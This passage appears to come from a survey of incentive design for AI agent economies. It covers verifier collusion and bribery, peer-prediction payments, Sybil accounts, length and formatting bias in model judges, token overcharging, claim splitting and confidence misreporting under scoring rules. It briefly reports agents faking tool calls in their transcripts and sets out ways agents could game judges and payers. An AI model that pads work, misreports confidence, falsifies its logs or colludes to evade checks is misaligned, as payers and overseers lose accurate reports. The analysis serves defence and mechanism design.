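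Rejecting everything would also leave most workers unpaid for good work if their pay depended on these verdicts, since 87% of the work in the games with short messages was correct. An economy that adopts the rule needs a way to deliver full logs, such as storage shared by the worker and verifier.

A complete log may also be false. Luo and colleagues mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and faked tool calls in their own transcripts. To prevent this, the tools could sign their outputs or record them in a log the worker can add to but not edit.

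The experiment did not include bribes. In an open economy, a principal that wants its verifier to take bribes can run an untrained model. The operator could refuse to count any approval without proof that the complete log had arrived. This would stop careless approvals whatever model the verifier used, but a bribed verifier could still receive the full log of bad work and approve it. The method is also unsuitable where recognising the required evidence takes judgement, because the training reward needs a program to check that the evidence arrived.

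### Paying verifiers when nobody knows the answer

For some work, the operator never learns the true answer and so cannot tell whether a verifier judged correctly. In these cases, peer prediction pays verifiers according to how their reports relate to one another. Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (2007), illustrate the method with clients who rate a plumber.

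At first, each client expects good work with a probability of 75%. A client that gets good work becomes more confident in the plumber and expects another client to get good work with a probability of 87%. After bad work, this falls to 39%. The operator compares the client's report with another client's and pays only if they match. A match on "good" pays \$1.54, and a match on "bad" pays \$2.62. If the other client is honest, the expected payments are:

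| Client's experience | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | \$1.34 | \$0.34 |
| Bad work | \$0.60 | \$1.60 |

An honest report earns the client \$1 more in both cases, even though the operator never sees the plumber's work. The payment for "bad" has to be higher because a client that got bad work is still not very sure that another client did too.

But the clients can earn more by ignoring the quality of the plumber's work. If they all agree to report "bad" every time, every report matches and pays \$2.62. Always reporting "good" pays \$1.54. Both pay more than the honest average of about \$1.40, and the operator learns nothing from either. A single client can't gain by leaving the pact, because a different report would not match. Jurca and Faltings had shown in earlier work that under every truthful scheme with two possible reports and one comparison, clients can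 earn more by agreeing to lie than by being honest. Agents that report probabilities can coordinate in a similar way.

### Which coalitions a payment scheme can resist

In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2009), Jurca and Faltings compare each client's report with at least three others and pay the most when all but one of the others agree with it. Honest clients rating a plumber, for example, will not always be unanimous, because even a good plumber sometimes does bad work. With four clients, a "bad" report earns \$12.37 if exactly one of the other three clients says "good", and a "good" report earns \$6.29 if exactly two of them do. Unanimous reports earn nothing and a lone dissenter earns a tiny amount, so each client has a reason to break a pact to give the same report if everyone else is following it.

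Honest clients earn about \$1.82 on average, but a client that got good work receives almost nothing about three quarters of the time. Jurca and Faltings also offer a cheaper version that costs about \$1.30 per report. Some pacts to lie remain stable under this version, but it pays their members less than honest reporting does.

The more expensive scheme still fails if the clients can give different reports and share the money. Suppose three of them always say "bad" and the fourth always says "good". The first three collect \$12.37 each and the fourth gets almost nothing, for a total of about \$37, compared with \$7.30 if all four are honest. The fourth client would prefer honesty if the others couldn't share their payments with it, but side payments can make all four better off. Jurca and Faltings conclude that no payment scheme can resist collusion when all the clients take part and can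 share their income, because they will choose the most profitable reports regardless of the truth.

The two papers reach different results for different coalitions:

| Who colludes | Can they share money? | What a payment scheme can do |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, giving reports by the same rule | No | Make honesty the only stable common rule, with at least four reports |
| Everyone, with different roles | No | Make some members earn less than through honesty, though stable pacts remain |
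| Everyone | Yes | Nothing |
| A minority | No | Make honesty best for each member, at a cost that rises steeply once colluders exceed a third |
| One principal with several accounts | Yes | Make an honest total of "good" and "bad" reports the most profitable |

The last two rows assume that everyone outside the coalition is honest. When more than half the reporters collude, no scheme can make honesty each reporter's best choice regardless of what the others do, because the colluders can offset any pattern of honest reports.

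Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems and usually found a scheme that worked even if all but one of the reports came from the same principal. This is possible because the scheme only requires the group to report the right number of good experiences, so individual accounts can still lie. The cost rises exponentially once the principal controls more than half of the accounts. The model also assumes that every account has really experienced the work, which is often untrue of a fake account.

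If agents know one another's reports before submitting their own, no scheme can make honesty strictly better than lying, because each agent's payment then depends only on its own report. The same report pays best whether the work was good or bad. An operator should therefore collect sealed reports, although this won't stop agents from sharing them privately.

Peer prediction also becomes expensive when the worker can offer bribes, because widening the margin by which honesty pays raises all the payments in proportion. In the two-client example, the margin is \$1 and the operator pays about \$1.40 per honest report. To outweigh a bribe of \$6 to one client, the operator would have to pay about \$8.40 per honest report.

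### Stakes that discourage splitting

*A Truth-Inducing Sybil Resistant Decentralized Blockchain Oracle*, by Cai, Fragkos and colleagues at the University of Toronto and the University of New Mexico, combines peer prediction with deposits in an oracle, a system that supplies a blockchain with facts from outside. Each voter puts down a deposit, answers a yes-or-no question and predicts what share of the other voters will say yes. The oracle scores these reports against one another and rewards only the voters with the highest scores. A voter with an unpopular opinion can therefore still expect a reward for reporting it, unlike in an oracle that pays only those who agree with the majority.

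A voter's influence on the answer grows more slowly than its stake, while its share of the reward grows faster. Suppose, for example, that influence is the square root of the stake and the reward share is the square of the stake. A principal that splits 100 credits evenly among four accounts, instead of keeping them in one, doubles its total influence from 10 to 20 but reduces its total reward share from 10,000 to 2,500.

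This should deter a principal that wants the reward from splitting its stake. But a principal that mainly wants to control the answer, perhaps because a worker is paying it, gets more influence from the same stake by splitting it. The rule also encourages collusion, because it gives separate parties a reason to pool their money in one account, up to the maximum stake that the oracle allows. Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off with Bitcoin rewards, where making rewards proportional to the square of work prevented splitting but encouraged mergers.

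### Detecting mutual praise

*Fortytwo*, the network whose agents rank one another's answers, forbids agents to rank their own and looks for pairs that support each other unusually often. It tracks $c_{ij}$, the share of rounds in which agent $i$ ranked agent $j$ in the top half, out of those in which both took part. If rankings were random, the expected value with $N$ agents would be

$$E[c_{ij}] = \frac{N}{2(N-1)}$$

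which is 0.56 for ten agents. The threshold for suspicion is typically 1.2 times this value, or 0.67. Above the threshold $\tau$, the network multiplies the pair's reputation weight by

$$e^{-\lambda (c_{ij} - \tau)}$$

where the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is typically between 10 and 20. For a pair at 0.9 and a coefficient of 10, the result is $e^{-2.33}$, or 0.097, so the pair keeps about a tenth of its weight. With a coefficient of 20, it keeps about 1%.

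Accurate judges can receive the same penalty. Suppose one of the ten agents gives answers that belong in the top half in 90% of rounds, and the other nine honestly rank it there each time. Each judge then has a support value of 0.9 for the strong agent, so the network cuts the weight to a tenth in all nine pairs, as if the judges were colluding with it. Requiring high support in both directions would not solve this, because two strong agents would honestly rank each other highly.

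The detector can also miss real favouritism. A pair whose support stays just below 0.67 loses no weight, even if honest judges would put the supported agent in the top half in only 20% of rounds.

A better test compares each judge's support for an agent with the other judges' support for it. If all nine judges rank the agent in the top half 90% of the time, none stands out, but if one does so 90% of the time and the others 40%, that judge deserves a closer look. That judge might still be the only expert in the group, and the comparison would fail if most judges were colluding.

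*Fortytwo* reports that, in simulations, attackers could not profit from more than one identity, given a coefficient above 10 and a long enough entry test. But its formula for the attacker's revenue leaves out the detector's threshold. Under that formula, two accounts that supported each other only at the chance level of 0.56 would receive about 0.4% of their normal reward. The actual detector would not penalise them, because 0.56 is below the threshold, so the formula overstates what attackers lose. In a separate test, accuracy stayed above 70% with up to 30% of agents ranking randomly or adversarially, but that test does not show how well the detector identifies agents that rank fairly except when they judge their friends.

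### Random assignment

A worker can't arrange a deal in advance if it doesn't know who will check its work. Cai and colleagues assign questions to voters at random for this reason. A coalition can then control a panel reliably only if it controls a large part of the whole pool. For a large pool, the chance that colluders form a majority on a randomly chosen panel is:

| Share of the pool that colludes | One verifier | Panel of 5 | Panel of 11 |
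|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 68.3% | 75.3% |

Larger panels of checkers help a lot against a small coalition and very little against one with 40% of the pool, and they make collusion more likely to succeed once colluders are the majority. They also cost more, since every member has to check the work. If Sybil identities are cheap, one principal may be able to control 40% of the pool, or even a majority, alone.

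A worker can also keep submitting filler. If 20% of the pool is colluding and each panel has five members, filler submitted for a 10-credit job earns 0.58 credits on average. Cheating is therefore profitable if the filler costs less than that to produce, unless rejected work carries a penalty.

The draw has to be unpredictable, but participants should be able to check it afterwards. *Fortytwo* chooses which answers each agent will compare by combining the agent's identifier with recent data from a blockchain. Nobody knows the result until the chain has fixed those data, and anyone can then repeat the calculation. This prevents an agent from choosing to compare only its colluding partners' answers, although it can still favour a partner's answer that comes up by chance.

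Random assignment probably does little to stop an agent that has learned to accept without evidence. The agent keeps its notes when its partner changes, and Cahyono found that the behaviour continued after such a change.

### Rewards for reporting a partner

The operator can also pay agents to expose a deal. *Breaking the Secret* (Qi Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Luo and colleagues cite, describes a scheme that rewards reports of collusion and penalises the participants they identify. In the bribery example, the verifier gets 3 credits for approving filler. If the operator confiscates bribes and pays more than 3 credits for proof of one, the verifier earns more by reporting the bribe. A worker that expects this has little reason to offer a bribe.

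The reward for reporting a bribe should be no larger than the penalty for whoever offered it. Otherwise, a principal could stage a bribe between two of its own accounts, report it and keep the difference. The operator also needs proof, such as a signed message, or verifiers could threaten honest workers with false reports. Such rewards cannot deter agents that have learned to accept unchecked work without making a deal, because they have nothing to report.

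## Verbosity inflation and the splitting of contributions

An agent can make one contribution look like more work without a second account or a corrupt verifier. Verbosity inflation means padding a contribution with length or items that add no value in order to raise the reward. This can work when the price depends on the amount of text, when the judge rates longer answers higher, or when the payout depends on the number of claims.

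An agent's output is inflated if the agent could remove text or combine items without the payer losing anything. Length alone does not show this, because a long proof may contain steps that the verifier needs, and a careful explanation of a code change can save the payer hours later. Deciding whether output is inflated takes judgement, while a program can count words or claims instantly, so payers have an obvious reason to count instead.

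### Charging by the token

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge per token. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time, and the same text can often be divided into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens instead of two. The customer receives the same word either way and cannot see how the model produced it.

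The provider's costs depend on how many tokens the model generates, but its revenue depends on how many it reports. If a token costs 2 credits to generate and sells for 3, honestly reporting two tokens earns a profit of 2 credits, and falsely reporting four earns 8. Competition can make this worse, because a dishonest provider could advertise half the usual price, report twice as many tokens as it generated, and earn as much per answer as an honest rival while taking the rival's customers.

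Providers find it harder to overstate their token counts if they have to reveal the model's next-token probabilities. Many providers use top-p sampling, which restricts each choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. A customer who sees the probabilities can reject any reported token that the model could not have chosen. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest division of the text into tokens that passes this check is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can always do it efficiently. But a provider can profit from any passing division that is longer than the true one, and a simple search often finds one.

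They tested this search on 600 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, a provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% when $p$ was 0.99, 1.8% when it was 0.95 and 0.28% when it was 0.90. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of the search for a wide range of profit margins. These results come from a setting that makes the model's output unusually random, which some people prefer for creative writing. They show what a provider could do under disclosure, not that any provider does it.

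A different price removes the incentive. The provider will report whichever division earns the most, so every division of the same text must cost the same. One possible division is into single characters, which means that the price of the text has to equal the sum of the prices of its characters:

$$r(\mathbf{t}) = \sum_{\sigma} \text{count}_{\sigma}(\mathbf{t}) \cdot r(\sigma)$$

Here $\mathbf{t}$ is the reported list of tokens, $\text{count}_{\sigma}(\mathbf{t})$ is the number of times character $\sigma$ appears in the text, and $r(\sigma)$ is its price. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that no other rule that sums per-token prices removes the incentive. If all characters cost the same, the customer pays per character.

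A provider can charge per character and keep its average profit margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At 4 credits per thousand tokens and a quarter of a token per character, for example, it would charge 1 credit per thousand characters. In the experiments, a provider with a 20% margin would still make a profit on 92.4% of outputs. The losses tend to come from outputs in languages other than English, which need more tokens for the same number of characters.

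Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that this per-character price does not stop padding, because a padded answer really does contain more characters. Padding is profitable whenever a character sells for more than it costs to generate, which must be true on average if the seller makes a profit. A fixed price per accepted job removes this reason to pad, but it gives the agent a reason to write as little as the verifier will accept. The agent also bears the cost when a job turns out to need a long answer.

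### Judges that prefer longer answers

Even when the price is fixed, an agent can profit from padding its work if the padding makes acceptance more likely. Two studies from 2026 differ widely on how strongly model judges favour length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers that people had already compared. They measured the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation for any judge was about 0.01.

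Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Soumik treated the two as equally good, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Norman and colleagues had tested the same five models:

| Judge | Correlation on ordinary answers (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) |
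|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Since the models are the same, the difference probably comes from the tests. Ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so a judge biased towards padding could still show almost no correlation if the longer answers were often worse. Soumik's test is closer to the attack, in which an agent lengthens an answer it already has. But the test is small, and Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for brevity amounts to six pairs out of 50. Norman and colleagues also caution against concluding that judges no longer have this bias, because they used only one set of judging instructions and switched off the built-in reasoning of several models.

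When one answer in a pair had been cut short, each of Soumik's five judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. An operator cannot fix the problem by telling a judge to prefer short answers, since that could also reward missing work.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. Soumik presented the same content as plain prose and in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points. Four of the judges favoured markdown by between 0.40 and 0.76 on the same scale, and GPT-4o by only 0.10. Two people who compared a sample of 30 pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it for 73% to 97% of the pairs. An agent may therefore gain more from formatting its answer than from lengthening it, with almost no effort.

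In *AudioJudge* (2025), every audio model tested also favoured the longer of two equally rated spoken answers. Judges of answers about images can favour detail even when it is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports judging accuracy above 65% on a benchmark where the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised this share to half, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Invented detail might therefore raise an answer's score more than repetition does, and a check for repeated text would miss it.

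### How a length correction works

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely known correction for length bias. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. The correction estimates what the model's win rate would have been if both models' answers had been the same length.

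Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a win from a sum of terms:

$$q = \text{logistic}\left(\text{model} + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + \text{instruction}\right)$$

The model term measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term adjusts for the difficulty of the task. $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, $s$ is its standard deviation and $\phi$ is the estimated effect of length for that model. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all the instructions with $\Delta L$ set to zero.

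Suppose the three terms for an answer add up to 1.0, with length contributing 0.6. The answer then has a 73% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is 0.4 and the chance is 60%.

The correction reduced the benefit of padding. One GPT-4 model's win rate had ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed, but after the correction the range was only 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98.

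However, the regression cannot distinguish a judge's preference for length from cases where the extra text made the answers better, because longer answers win more often in both. If the 0.6 in the example came from proof steps that the task required, the correction removes 13 percentage points that the agent earned. A single estimate of $\phi$ also covers all of a model's answers, so an agent that pads easy answers and writes necessarily long proofs gets the same adjustment for both. Dubois and colleagues describe the comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption. That comparison makes little sense when shortening the better answer would remove part of what made it better.

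Correcting for length can also create a new way to cheat. If a model gives very short answers wherever it would do badly, the regression may attribute its losses to length and raise its score. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 answers that won 3.7% of comparisons before correction. Correction without a safeguard raised the win rate to 25.9%. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

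A further difficulty is that agent economies often pay for one job at a time. A regression fitted to hundreds of comparisons can adjust an agent's overall rating, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular long answer deserves payment, or in assessing a newcomer that has submitted only three answers. For single jobs, an operator could instead test judges on padded answers, as Soumik did, and use a judge that does not favour them.

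### One finding, five claims

If the payer counts claims, an agent can inflate its work without padding by splitting one finding into several claims. Suppose an agent checks a company's accounting software and earns 1 credit for each accepted claim. It finds that one function rounds currency wrongly, which affects five reports. It could describe the faulty function in one claim, but it submits a separate claim for each report. All five are true, so even a perfect verifier accepts them, and the agent earns 5 credits for one finding.

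Unlike the same work resubmitted under several names, these claims all come from one account and each describes a different symptom. Limits on accounts therefore don't help, and software that looks for copies may find nothing. Like a fee per account, a fee per claim removes the gain only when it reaches the full credit, and then honest claims earn nothing either.

The payer could instead pay for the marginal value of the whole submission. If repairing the function is worth 1 credit, the agent earns 1 credit however many claims it submits. The payer must not calculate a leave-one-out payment for each claim separately, though:

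| Payout rule | Agent submits one claim | Agent submits five claims |
|---|---|---|
| One credit per accepted claim | 1 | 5 |
| Marginal value of the whole submission | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out for each claim, any one of which reveals the fault | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out for each claim, all of which are needed to find the fault | 1 | 5 |

If the payer wants to process claims one at a time, it can pay each for what it adds to the claims before it. In the example, the first claim earns 1 credit and the other four earn nothing. Let $W$ be the work that the payer already has and $c_1, \ldots, c_k$ the agent's claims. The payments add up to

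$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl[v(W \cup \{c_1, \ldots, c_j\}) - v(W \cup \{c_1, \ldots, c_{j-1}\})\bigr] = v(W \cup \{c_1, \ldots, c_k\}) - v(W)$$

because all the terms in between cancel. The total does not depend on how the agent divides its finding, so the payer never has to decide whether it split the work dishonestly. An agent that finds five unrelated faults, each worth 1 credit, still earns 5.

The rule works only if the payer notices that the claims have a common cause. A payer that values each of the five symptoms at 1 credit will still pay 5 credits. The payer could instead group claims that the same repair would resolve and pay once per group, which takes less work than valuing every claim. But that would underpay an agent whose separate claims save the payer a long search for everything the fault affects.

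### Paying for the right to speak

A system can also discourage padding by making agents pay for the space that their messages take up. Fan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Communication*, do this with an auction called DALA (Dynamic Auction-based Language Agent), for teams of agents that solve problems together. In each round, every agent drafts a message and a trained network predicts how much it would help the team. The agent's bid is

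$$b = \max\left(0,\ \frac{v - \bar{v}}{\sigma + \epsilon} \cdot \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

where $v$ is the predicted value of the message, $\bar{v}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values in that round, $L$ is the message's length in tokens and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An agent whose message is no better than average bids nothing and stays silent. Others send a full message, a summary or keywords, depending on their value per token.

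The auctioneer picks the messages with the highest total bid that fit within a token budget. As in the VCG auction described earlier, each winner pays the amount that the other agents lose because that winner took part. Suppose the budget is 100 tokens, and agents A, B and C bid 5, 4 and 3 for messages of 60, 40 and 40 tokens. A and B win with a total of 9. If A had not taken part, B and C would have won with a total of 7. With A present, the others get only B's 4, so A pays the difference of 3. The payments are deductions from the agent's reward in training rather than money, so the agent learns to speak only when its message is worth the space.

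With GPT-4 Turbo as the underlying model, DALA answered 84.32% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The best competing team method scored 83.94% and a single agent 82.14%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DALA scored 96.18% with about 6.25 million tokens. The closest competitor scored 95.83% with 7.5 million, and another method scored 92.45% with 26 million. A single agent used 3.5 million but scored 85.40%. DALA's accuracy gains over the best rival are small, and its token savings depend heavily on which method it is compared with. Its token use on MMLU is uncertain because the paper gives both 181,000 and 380,000.

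Tests that removed parts of the system are better evidence that charging for length matters. Without the payments, average token use nearly doubled, from 3.22 million to 6.23 million, and accuracy on MMLU fell to 77.48%. When bids ignored length, token use rose to 4.91 million and accuracy fell to 79.16%.

Like a length correction, the auction can penalise messages that need to be long. A 100-token message with a standardised value of 2 has a bid of 0.02 per token, while a 10-token message with a value of 0.5 has a bid of 0.05. If the budget is 100 tokens, the short message wins, although the long one's standardised value is four times as high.

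Fan and colleagues report no test against agents that try to game the auction. They trained all the agents to help the same team, and a value network, rather than agents seeking private profit, set the bids. In an open economy, an agent could learn to write messages that this network overrates, much as it could with a model judge. A principal with two agents might also gain by splitting a message between them. If it divided the 100-token message above into two 50-token halves, each with a standardised value of 1, the bid for each half would be 0.02 per token, and the total bid for the same text would double.

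## Confidence manipulation

In an agent economy, agents can report how confident they are in their answers. Payers can then rely less on low-confidence answers, verifiers can check those first, and groups of agents can give more weight to their more confident members. Each use gives agents a reason to lie. Confidence manipulation means that an agent reports a confidence that differs from its belief because the report affects its pay, influence or chance of selection. For a language model, belief here means the probability it would report if nothing depended on the report.

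### Manipulation and honest error

Suppose two agents both report 90% confidence and are both right 60% of the time. One believes its reports and is miscalibrated, while the other believes its chance of being right is 60% and exaggerates to win work. Their records look identical, but an operator can tell them apart by changing the payout rule and asking similar questions, because only the exaggerating agent should change its reports. An operator that only wants usable numbers can treat a 90% report from either agent as 60%, but this correction stops working if the agent changes its reporting habits or opens a new account.

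A poor record is weak evidence of manipulation because honest error is common. Reid and colleagues list frequent misstatements of confidence among the ways language models are unreliable, and say such failures are still hard to characterise scientifically.

Instead of relying on the confidence a model states, an operator could use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. *The Confident Liar* (2026) tests this kind of confidence in debates between two agents, a Constructor and an Auditor, while a model judge scores their reasoning and flags critical failures. For the Constructor, a flawed piece of reasoning had lower confidence than a sound one 80% of the time, compared with 63% for the Auditor and 50% for guessing. If this pattern holds elsewhere, confidence is least informative in the role closest to a verifier's. However, the study compares confidence with the judge's opinion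 of the reasoning, not with the correct answer. In an open economy, the principal also runs the model, so it could report false word probabilities as easily as a false confidence percentage.

### Paying for an honest probability

A natural payout rule pays the agent credits equal to its stated confidence if its answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. An agent that believes its answer has a 0.6 chance of being right expects 0.36 credits if it reports 0.6 and 0.60 if it reports 1.0. It does best by always claiming to be certain, so the payer learns nothing from the report.

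The Brier rule fixes this by paying one credit minus the squared error. If $r$ is the report and $x$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the payment is $1-(r-x)^2$. For an agent with a belief of 0.6, the two rules compare as follows:

| Reported confidence | Expected pay if a right answer earns the stated confidence | Expected pay under the Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
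| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The Brier rule is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means an agent maximises its expected payment only by reporting its true belief. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces such rules back to meteorologists in the 1950s.

There is a short proof that covers a whole family of these rules. Take any strictly convex function $G$, meaning a curve that bends upwards everywhere, and pay

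$$s(r,x) = G(r) + G'(r)(x-r)$$

An agent with belief $p$ expects $x$ to equal $p$ on average, so if it reports $r$, its expected payment is $G(r)+G'(r)(p-r)$. This is the height, at $p$, of the tangent to the curve $G$ at $r$. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point where they touch, so the expected payment is $G(p)$ when the agent reports $p$ and less for any other report. The Brier rule comes from $G(p) = 1-p(1-p)$. Every strictly proper rule has this form, if we allow for curves with corners.

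The choice of curve affects how heavily a rule penalises different mistakes. If the true probability is 0.7, the Brier rule gives a better expected score to a report of 0.51 than to one of 0.9, while the spherical rule, another common choice, gives the better score to 0.9. The logarithmic rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome. An agent that reports certainty and is wrong loses an unlimited amount, which no agent can pay.

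Under the Brier rule, an agent that believes the probability is $p$ but reports $r$ loses $(r-p)^2$ credits on average. Because the difference is squared, small lies cost very little, and reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6 costs only 0.01 credits. Suppose that more confident agents also get more work, so that each extra 0.1 of reported confidence brings in 0.04 credits of profit. The agent's best report is then 0.8. In general, if a full unit of confidence is worth $b$ credits elsewhere and the operator multiplies the Brier payment by $s$, the best report is $p + b/(2s)$, up to a maximum of 1. Multiplying the payment by ten would lower the best report from 0.8 to 0.62. A proper scoring rule therefore keeps reports close to honest only if its payments are large compared with what the agent can gain elsewhere by exaggerating.

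The rule also pays an ignorant agent. A report of 0.5 earns 0.75 credits whatever the outcome, so a principal could open any number of uninformed accounts and collect that sum on each. The operator can subtract 0.75 credits from every payment without changing which report is best. An honest agent with belief $p$ then expects $(p-0.5)^2$ credits, which is zero at $p=0.5$ and 0.01 at $p=0.6$. However, some payments become negative, so agents need a deposit to cover them. A principal could still profit by submitting copies of an informed report from several accounts.

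### When only the best score wins

These proofs assume that the operator pays every agent its own score. Many markets reward only the leaders, for instance when buyers hire the top-ranked agent. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and a second believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If the first reports 0.95 instead, it scores better whenever the event happens, which it thinks has an 80% chance.

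People do this in real competitions. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition without a random element can always make honesty strictly best. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some reports must lead to the same result. Their repair is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With $n$ agents and scores $R_i$ between 0 and 1, agent $i$ wins with probability

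$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\right)$$

Each agent starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with the difference between its score and the others' average. An agent cannot affect the others' scores, so it does best by maximising its own expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting honestly. In the example, the first forecaster thinks it has a 50.5% chance of winning if it reports 0.8 and a 49.4% chance if it reports 0.95.

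The lottery gives skilled forecasters only a small advantage. No agent can have more than a $2/n$ chance of winning, so the best of ten agents wins at most 20% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a version for many events, which runs a separate lottery for each event and gives a prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%. Correlated events provide much less information, which could matter if an economy scores an agent on fifty related questions about one piece of software.

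The first lottery is also vulnerable to Sybil attacks. When all scores are equal, every account has the same chance of winning, so submitting copies of a report from extra accounts pays, as it does when a pool is split equally.

### A safe profit from disagreement

A proper scoring rule makes honesty best for one agent alone, but agents that disagree can do better together. Suppose two agents believe that an answer has a probability of 0.4 and 0.8 of being right. They can both report 0.6 instead:

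| Reports | Total pay if the answer is right | Total pay if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 (honest) | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.68 | 1.28 |

The agents together gain 0.08 credits whatever happens, which economists call arbitrage. Under the Brier rule, this gain equals the sum of the squared distances between the agents' beliefs and their average, so agents that disagree three times as much gain nine times as much.

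Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that every strictly proper rule that scores agents separately on yes-or-no questions lets a coalition gain by coordinating its forecasts. Paying agents for their score relative to the average prevents this only when the coalition includes everyone, because total pay is then fixed. The members need not know about the scheme, because an intermediary such as a web portal could collect their honest forecasts, submit the average and keep the extra pay.

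If the parties are separate, they have to share the money for the pact to work. In the example, when an agent reports 0.6, it expects its own payment to fall by 0.04 credits and its partner's to rise by 0.12. Either agent would gain by secretly reporting its true belief, so the pact, like a bribe, is safer when one principal owns both accounts.

The payer spends more money for less information. The average of the two reports is still 0.6, but the payer can no longer see that the agents disagreed and may trust the result too much. It also can't tell which agent is the better forecaster. The average may also move away from 0.6, because any shared report between about 0.56 and 0.63 guarantees these two agents a profit.

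Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, found a strictly proper rule that removes the opportunity if every report stays a fixed distance $\epsilon$ away from 0 and 1. With $S$ as the sum of all $n$ agents' reports, agent $i$ receives

$$\left(S-\frac{n}{2}\right)^{k} + k\,(x-r_i)\left(S-\frac{n}{2}\right)^{k-1}$$

where $k$ is an even number. A coalition's total payment then depends on its members' reports only through their sum. If $k$ is greater than $(n+2)/(2\epsilon)$, raising that sum loses the coalition money when the answer turns out wrong, and lowering it loses money when the answer turns out right. No change is therefore safe.

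With five agents and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, $k$ has to exceed 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could reach about $10^{13}$. The operator could scale all payments down, but agents whose reports average close to 0.5 would then earn almost nothing whatever they reported. The rule also fails to pay more accurate agents more. When the reports add up to more than $n/2$, an agent with a lower report earns more than one with a higher report, even if the answer is right.

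Freeman and colleagues consider a weaker guarantee more practical. An operator could pay one credit whenever an agent gives more than 50% to the outcome that occurs. This rule offers no arbitrage, but an agent with a belief of 0.6 could report 0.9 and earn the same. They therefore combine such rules with a payment to every agent based on the median report's score. An agent whose report might determine the median then has a reason to report its exact belief. Lying never earns more than honesty, and it earns less for some combinations of the other agents' reports.

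Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper rule could prevent arbitrage entirely. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) showed that such rules exist. As in the earlier rule, a coalition's total payment depends only on its average report, and any change to this average lowers that total in at least one outcome.

### Outcomes that are missing or under the agent's control

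A scoring rule also needs an outcome to compare with the agent's report, such as a test that passes or fails, or a forecast that resolves on a set date. For an essay or a legal opinion, there may never be one. The operator could use a judge's verdict instead, but then the agent's best report is the probability that the judge will approve. An agent that thinks its answer is 60% likely to be correct and 90% likely to be approved should report 0.9. Peer prediction replaces the outcome with other agents' reports, which exposes it to the collusion problems described earlier.

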